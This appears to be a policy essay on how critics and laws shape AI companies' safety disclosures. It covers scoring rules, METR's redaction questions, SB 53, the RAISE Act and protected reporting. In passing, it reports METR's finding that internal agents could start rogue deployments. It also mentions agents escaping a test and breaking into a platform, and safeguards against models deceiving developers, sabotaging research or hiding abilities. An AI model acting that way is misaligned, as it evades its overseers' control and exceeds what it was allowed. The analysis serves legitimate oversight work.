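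A company also has to decide whether to publish an item before it knows how critics will judge it. Suppose an item has a 60 percent chance of being judged sound, a sound item scores 1, and a missing item scores 0. If a flawed item scores −1, publishing scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the company scores higher by publishing. If a flawed item scores −3, the average falls to 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the company scores higher by leaving the item out, even though it is probably sound. If critics also score a missing item at −1, the company scores higher by publishing, because −0.6 is better than −1.

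Partial credit can reward empty prose. Under the second rule, B could raise its score from 2 to 6 by adding eight items that contain no information, at half a point each. An empty item should therefore score the same as a missing one. A misleading item should score less, because a reader who believes it is worse off than one who knows nothing. The LessWrong rule needs the same limit, since a poor but honest card is better than no card, though a deceptive one may not be.

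### How real assessments treat missing items

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is a useful example because it gives a score, quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for each of 12 developers on each of 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

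A developer scores zero for a missing commitment, as seven of the 12 did on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, but Anthropic received 75 percent for describing such a position in detail, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft each received 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Even a vague mention scores higher on that criterion than silence, so no company could raise its score by deleting one.

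The study does less to discourage padding, because it assesses whether a company has made a commitment, not how good it is. It also warns that written commitments may not match what a company does. A developer could raise its score by adding a paragraph about an audit committee, even if the committee never meets.

The bigger problem is that the study covers only companies that had published a policy. Cohere ranks last with 8 percent, while a developer that published nothing does not appear in the ranking. An executive at such a developer might conclude that publishing a thin policy would only put the company in last place. Adding a row at 0 percent for each company without a published policy would fix this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index partly avoids the problem by also scoring companies that do not submit a report.

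Readers can also mistake a low percentage for evidence of unusual negligence. A headline saying that Anthropic scored 34 percent would be accurate, but it would sound like a failure to anyone who did not know that the median was 18 percent. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades, and the study says that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A fair headline would include the median or name the companies that had no policy to score.

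Companies may leave some gaps because filling them would invite criticism later. All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The study recommends that companies define this explicitly, partly because outsiders could then see if a company weakened its standards. A company that expects to change its mind would rather not give critics that reference point. It may also not know how to quantify the risk, and the scores don't show which reason applies. A critic who wants companies to publish a risk limit should give credit for one that is explicit but too high, and argue for a lower one.

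### Criticizing what a company withheld

Some of the most important information is in passages the company has removed. METR assesses redactions with four questions:

1. What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Are the reasons it gave in public the right ones?
3. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing?
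4. Do any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

METR applied these questions to five redactions in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic said four were to protect its intellectual property and the fifth was for public safety. One of the four contained no intellectual property, but METR accepted that it was commercially sensitive. METR thought the label on the fifth should also have mentioned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

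The questions let a critic object to a particular redaction without accusing the company of secrecy in general. Anthropic could satisfy METR's complaint about the public safety label by changing a few words. To satisfy the complaint about the passage it could have partly released, it would have to publish more. Hiding the redaction or dropping the report would not help it in either case.

Readers without access can count the missing passages if the company marks them, and they can read the stated reasons. But they cannot judge whether a hidden passage undermines the conclusion, so they should ask the company to let someone independent read the hidden passages and publish an answer to the fourth question. That question mattered more for METR's November 2026 assessment, which Anthropic redacted much more heavily.

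Even with full access, the four questions cover only what a company wrote down and then removed. Anthropic also gave METR private information that the report left out, and METR did not assess whether each of those omissions was appropriate. A company could avoid redactions by never putting sensitive facts in the draft, and critics who count redactions would then reward it for appearing open. A report with five marked and explained redactions may therefore deserve more trust than one with none.

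### The case against leniency

Some critics think AI companies already get too much courtesy. An essay on LessWrong argues that safety researchers treat the companies as good-faith partners, partly because they know the employees socially and see them as well-meaning. Meanwhile, the companies decide what outside evaluators may examine and how to describe the results. A reviewer who starts from the company's account and politely asks for clarifications has already accepted the company's view of what matters.

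The essay also points out that He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos, faced a much faster and harsher reaction than AI companies do, although the author considers the stakes in AI considerably higher. The author thinks the head of an AI company would be deterred from risky tactics mainly by the belief that getting caught would permanently damage the company's public standing, and lenient critics weaken that belief.

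A related complaint, made in a March 2026 essay in the podcast feed *LessWrong (30+ Karma)*, is that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from companies. If so, a critic who carefully establishes each flaw may help create the impression that a model is safe until someone proves otherwise. Critics can keep the burden on the company by stating what it has failed to show, for example by writing "The report does not establish that the monitoring works" rather than "We found no evidence that the monitoring fails."

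Softening findings also makes a critic less credible. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is assessing. He fears that a lukewarm report would lose him the job and any future evaluation work, so he decides to write a favorable one. The story illustrates an incentive but isn't evidence that any real evaluator gave in to it. Still, readers cannot tell whether a reviewer softened a finding to encourage disclosure or to keep access. Once they learn that a reviewer does either, they will discount the reviewer's praise as well, and companies will gain less from earning it.

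This is a good argument against softening verdicts to reward openness, but a weaker one against pairing, because a critic can name the silent rivals and still call the published document inadequate.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, shows how severe such criticism can be. The review, published by MIRI, covers the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concludes that the companies have not outlined an adequate strategy for catastrophic risk. In their policies, none of the five companies stated how much remaining risk it would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities. NASA and some companies in established industries do publish numerical estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

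Collman and colleagues also showed exactly where the companies' wording was too strong. Google DeepMind had described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm". Collman and colleagues inserted "we assess to" before "pose", because a company knows only what its tests found, and a dangerous model might pass them. Companies can't easily dismiss this kind of criticism as unfair, and they can respond to it by adding the missing words.

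Collman and colleagues drew some of their criticism from Anthropic's own admissions. Anthropic had written in its policy that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial source of risk. Collman and colleagues used the first passage as an obvious counterexample to the second. But they also thanked Anthropic for pointing out the gap, and wrote that explicit omissions in a policy were better than hidden ones. Anthropic would therefore have gained nothing with these critics by deleting the passage.

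Their review is weaker on comparison. To save time, they spent most of it on Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose policies they considered stronger. This was reasonable, because if the best policies fail, the others probably do too, but it directed the most detailed criticism at the companies with better policies. When they objected that Anthropic had dropped a promise to plan its finances around a possible pause, they added that no other company in the review had ever mentioned such planning. A similar sentence after each major objection would have made the comparison fair with little extra work.

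They also said Anthropic could answer their criticism by publishing numerical estimates of the risk from all sources, including those nobody has thought of. They expected people to dispute the numbers and wanted them published partly for that reason. They also predicted that the companies' beliefs would turn out to be poorly justified, so an executive might reasonably doubt that publishing the estimates would reduce the criticism at all. Critics who want the numbers could promise in advance to treat an honest but disputable estimate as better than none, even if they go on to dispute it.

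The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The essay against leniency concedes that public pressure may make companies less transparent, especially if it falls disproportionately on the more open ones. It recommends that rating systems penalize companies that publish no safety policy or hide incidents, and that critics encourage transparency without overpraising it. The LessWrong post that proposes the rule expresses at least as much suspicion of the companies' motives, and recommends skepticism toward claims based on private evidence unless the company shows that evidence to a trusted outsider.

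They disagree about whether to talk to the companies' staff. The rule's author wants critics to explain to employees what is wrong with a card and how to improve it. The essay's author thinks most such requests are wasted, because the employees either cannot change anything or have strong reasons to ignore them. METR's experience partly supports both views, since its private questions improved Anthropic's reports but did not fix every weak argument. A critic can send the questions privately and publish the review on the planned date, whatever the company replies.

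## What disclosure laws and protected reporting change

Critics cannot make a silent developer reveal what it has withheld, but a law can. If a law requires every large developer to publish a safety policy and report its test results, a developer can no longer respond to criticism by going completely silent, though it can still respond by saying as little as the law allows.

Suppose that, in the extended model of trusted and less trusted companies, a law requires a disclosure level of at least 0.03. When failing scrutiny carried an extra penalty of 0.2 and silence carried none, the company that observers gave a 35 percent chance of being good chose a level of 0.055, so the law would not affect it. If critics became twice as harsh, that company would prefer 0.015 but have to disclose at 0.03. The most trusted company, which would otherwise say nothing, would also disclose at exactly 0.03.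 How much the public learns from companies under heavy criticism would then depend on what the law requires them to disclose.

A disclosure law also makes missing information easier to interpret. Without one, a developer that leaves out its test results can say that staff ran out of time, and outsiders can rarely check. If the law requires the results, that excuse amounts to admitting a violation.

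### What the rules require

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The bill's text, listed in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these larger companies to publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, and the risks of models they use internally.

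The company must also publish a report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Under this rule, Google could not lawfully release a covered model and publish the results weeks later, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI could still argue that a model like GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, but the answer would depend on computing power, not on how OpenAI uses the word.

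Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

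The law's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm on a catastrophic scale, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts on a German wiki but, as far as the public knows, injured nobody. OpenAI would have had to report that episode only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework covers many cases that the law does not.

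New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration site in November and that companies must report incidents within 72 hours. An amendment cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A third state, Illinois, has passed a law that takes effect in 2027.

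The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but still has to obey the Act. Under the Code, developers send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may not see much of what the AI Office receives.

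| Rule | What the public sees | Deadline for reporting incidents to government | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework and other disclosures | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
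| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025; the Act as adopted allowed fines from August 2026 |

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard.

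If Congress or a federal agency adopts equivalent or stricter rules, companies may not have to report everything twice. All three state laws let developers meet certain duties by following qualifying federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

### Why a company might promise less

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, but leaves the company to decide most of what the framework promises. Consider two versions of a commitment:

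> Before each release, we will measure whether the model helps at least 50 novices plan a biological attack.

> Before each release, we assess biological risks using methods we consider appropriate.

Either sentence could appear in a framework that meets the law. A company that tests only 40 novices has broken the first promise, but it would be hard to prove that any company had broken the second. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second even if the company intended to test 50 novices.

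The fine gives companies little reason to be this cautious. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. But a court's finding that a developer broke the law could also embarrass the developer, worry its customers and help people who are suing it. These harms resemble the public reaction to a broken promise, except that a court has confirmed the promise was broken.

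The first public dispute of this kind came in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place.

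*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

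The Midas Project replied that one of OpenAI's less advanced models had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, so the dispute has no public outcome. It shows that an outside group can allege lawbreaking based on a mismatch between two published documents. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law therefore gives careful readers of system cards more power, and companies more reason to fear them.

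The dispute also shows why a company might prefer loose wording. If OpenAI had written plainly that a "high" rating alone triggered the safeguards, it could not have made this defence. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but contains no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. Other developers will therefore learn to write ambiguously if courts accept whatever reading of an ambiguous promise the company prefers, but clear writing becomes the safer choice if courts read unclear terms against the company that wrote them.

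The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. The front page of the complaint does not cite SB 53, which makes the suit a poor guide to how the state will enforce published safety frameworks. SB 53 may still be relevant, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other laws.

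### Whether companies have already weakened their policies

Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. This timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite seven months before California enacted the law, and Anthropic did not give SB 53 as a reason.

Anthropic also had a way to limit its legal exposure without changing the policy. In December 2025 it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A company can thus put what the law requires in one document and publish its more ambitious plans in another, where breaking them does not violate its duty to follow the statutory framework. The company still cannot make materially misleading statements in either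 document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

This arrangement makes the law's effect harder to measure. A researcher who sees a short, vague compliance document might conclude that the company had cut back its promises, when the detailed ones are still on another page. It is better to compare everything the company had promised in late 2025 with everything it promises now, noting which promises the state can enforce.

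The law also makes some kinds of retreat harder. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with radiological and nuclear weapons, so the framework the law requires from Anthropic must address them.

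More detailed requirements would leave less room for vague promises. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make in carrying out the law. New York may be able to act faster, since the RAISE Act gives a new office in its financial regulator the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Those rules could require specific facts, such as how many testers a company used and whether it tested the released version.

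Audits would help show whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. California legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) reports that a proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms. An auditor can check a precise promise far more easily than a vague one, so audits on their own would strengthen the incentive to be vague. They would work better alongside rules about what a framework must specify.

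Employees can also reveal violations, and SB 53 bars developers from punishing some who do. It protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. The law does not list independent evaluators among the permitted recipients, so the new provisions would not have clearly protected the three OpenAI researchers for giving information to METR, even if everything they say about their dismissal is true.

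### Letting an outsider see the evidence

A developer can also reduce its exposure by showing sensitive evidence to an evaluator and letting the evaluator publish the conclusions. METR tried this in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving.

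METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information could be published, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication but did not need their approval. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some of its reports for approval.

METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down. This was uncomfortable for all four companies, but METR reached the conclusion about the group and tried not to invite comparisons, so no company had to face the bad publicity alone.

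Because of that protection, a reader cannot tell from the main conclusion which company had the weakest monitoring, so customers and regulators cannot pressure the one that most needs to improve. METR also let any company leave without explanation until that company had approved the use of its private information. Four companies stayed, but if a fifth had seen its private report and withdrawn, the public would not have learned of it under this arrangement.

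METR described other compromises, including mentioning redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report. SB 53 is stricter, since it requires companies to describe their redactions. METR also held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. That is a reasonable standard, but METR linked it to its need for good working relationships with the companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

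METR plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The same four companies now know how METR handles bad news, so it will be informative to see whether they take part again. A future agreement could prevent companies from leaving without the public knowing, for example by having METR announce the participants at the start. Some companies might then refuse to join, but the public would know which ones had agreed and then left.

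### Protecting people who report mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System offers stronger protection, and gives it to individuals. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

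The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting program the next year. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licenses for the mistakes they reported. NASA has no such power, so it took over the reports in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can write to NASA about mistakes they make or see. Analysts may call them for details. The analysts then remove names and other identifying facts, warn the aviation authorities about urgent hazards, and put reports in a database that anyone can search. The FAA's regulations prohibit it from using the reports to punish people, unless they involve crimes or accidents.

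The FAA may still learn about a violation in some other way, such as from radar. In that case it can record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person meets the conditions in its Advisory Circular 00-46:

- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
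- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

People have sent in more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when confidentiality is reliable and reporting reduces the punishment. It is weaker evidence that the system prevents crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The number of reports about a hazard also does not show how common it is, since people choose whether to report.

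Protected reporting also has drawbacks for the public. A passenger can read about a dangerous approach but cannot find out which pilot flew it or, usually, which airline was responsible. A careless pilot may also keep a license that the FAA would otherwise have suspended. The conditions for protection reduce this risk by excluding deliberate violations and people with recent violations, but someone has to decide whether a mistake was inadvertent.

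A protected reporting system for AI could let a researcher tell a neutral body that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, without risking dismissal for an honest report or an inadvertent error. SB 53 keeps companies' incident reports confidential, but it does not reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own violation or protect employees who report to a technical body outside government.

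Anonymity would also be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly and maintain American aircraft, so removing a name usually hides who filed a report. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so readers could easily identify the company behind a report that an agent had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into a software platform. California will face this difficulty in 2027, when it publishes its first annual summary of incidents. To hide the companies' identities, the state may have to remove the technical details that other developers need to avoid the same mistakes.
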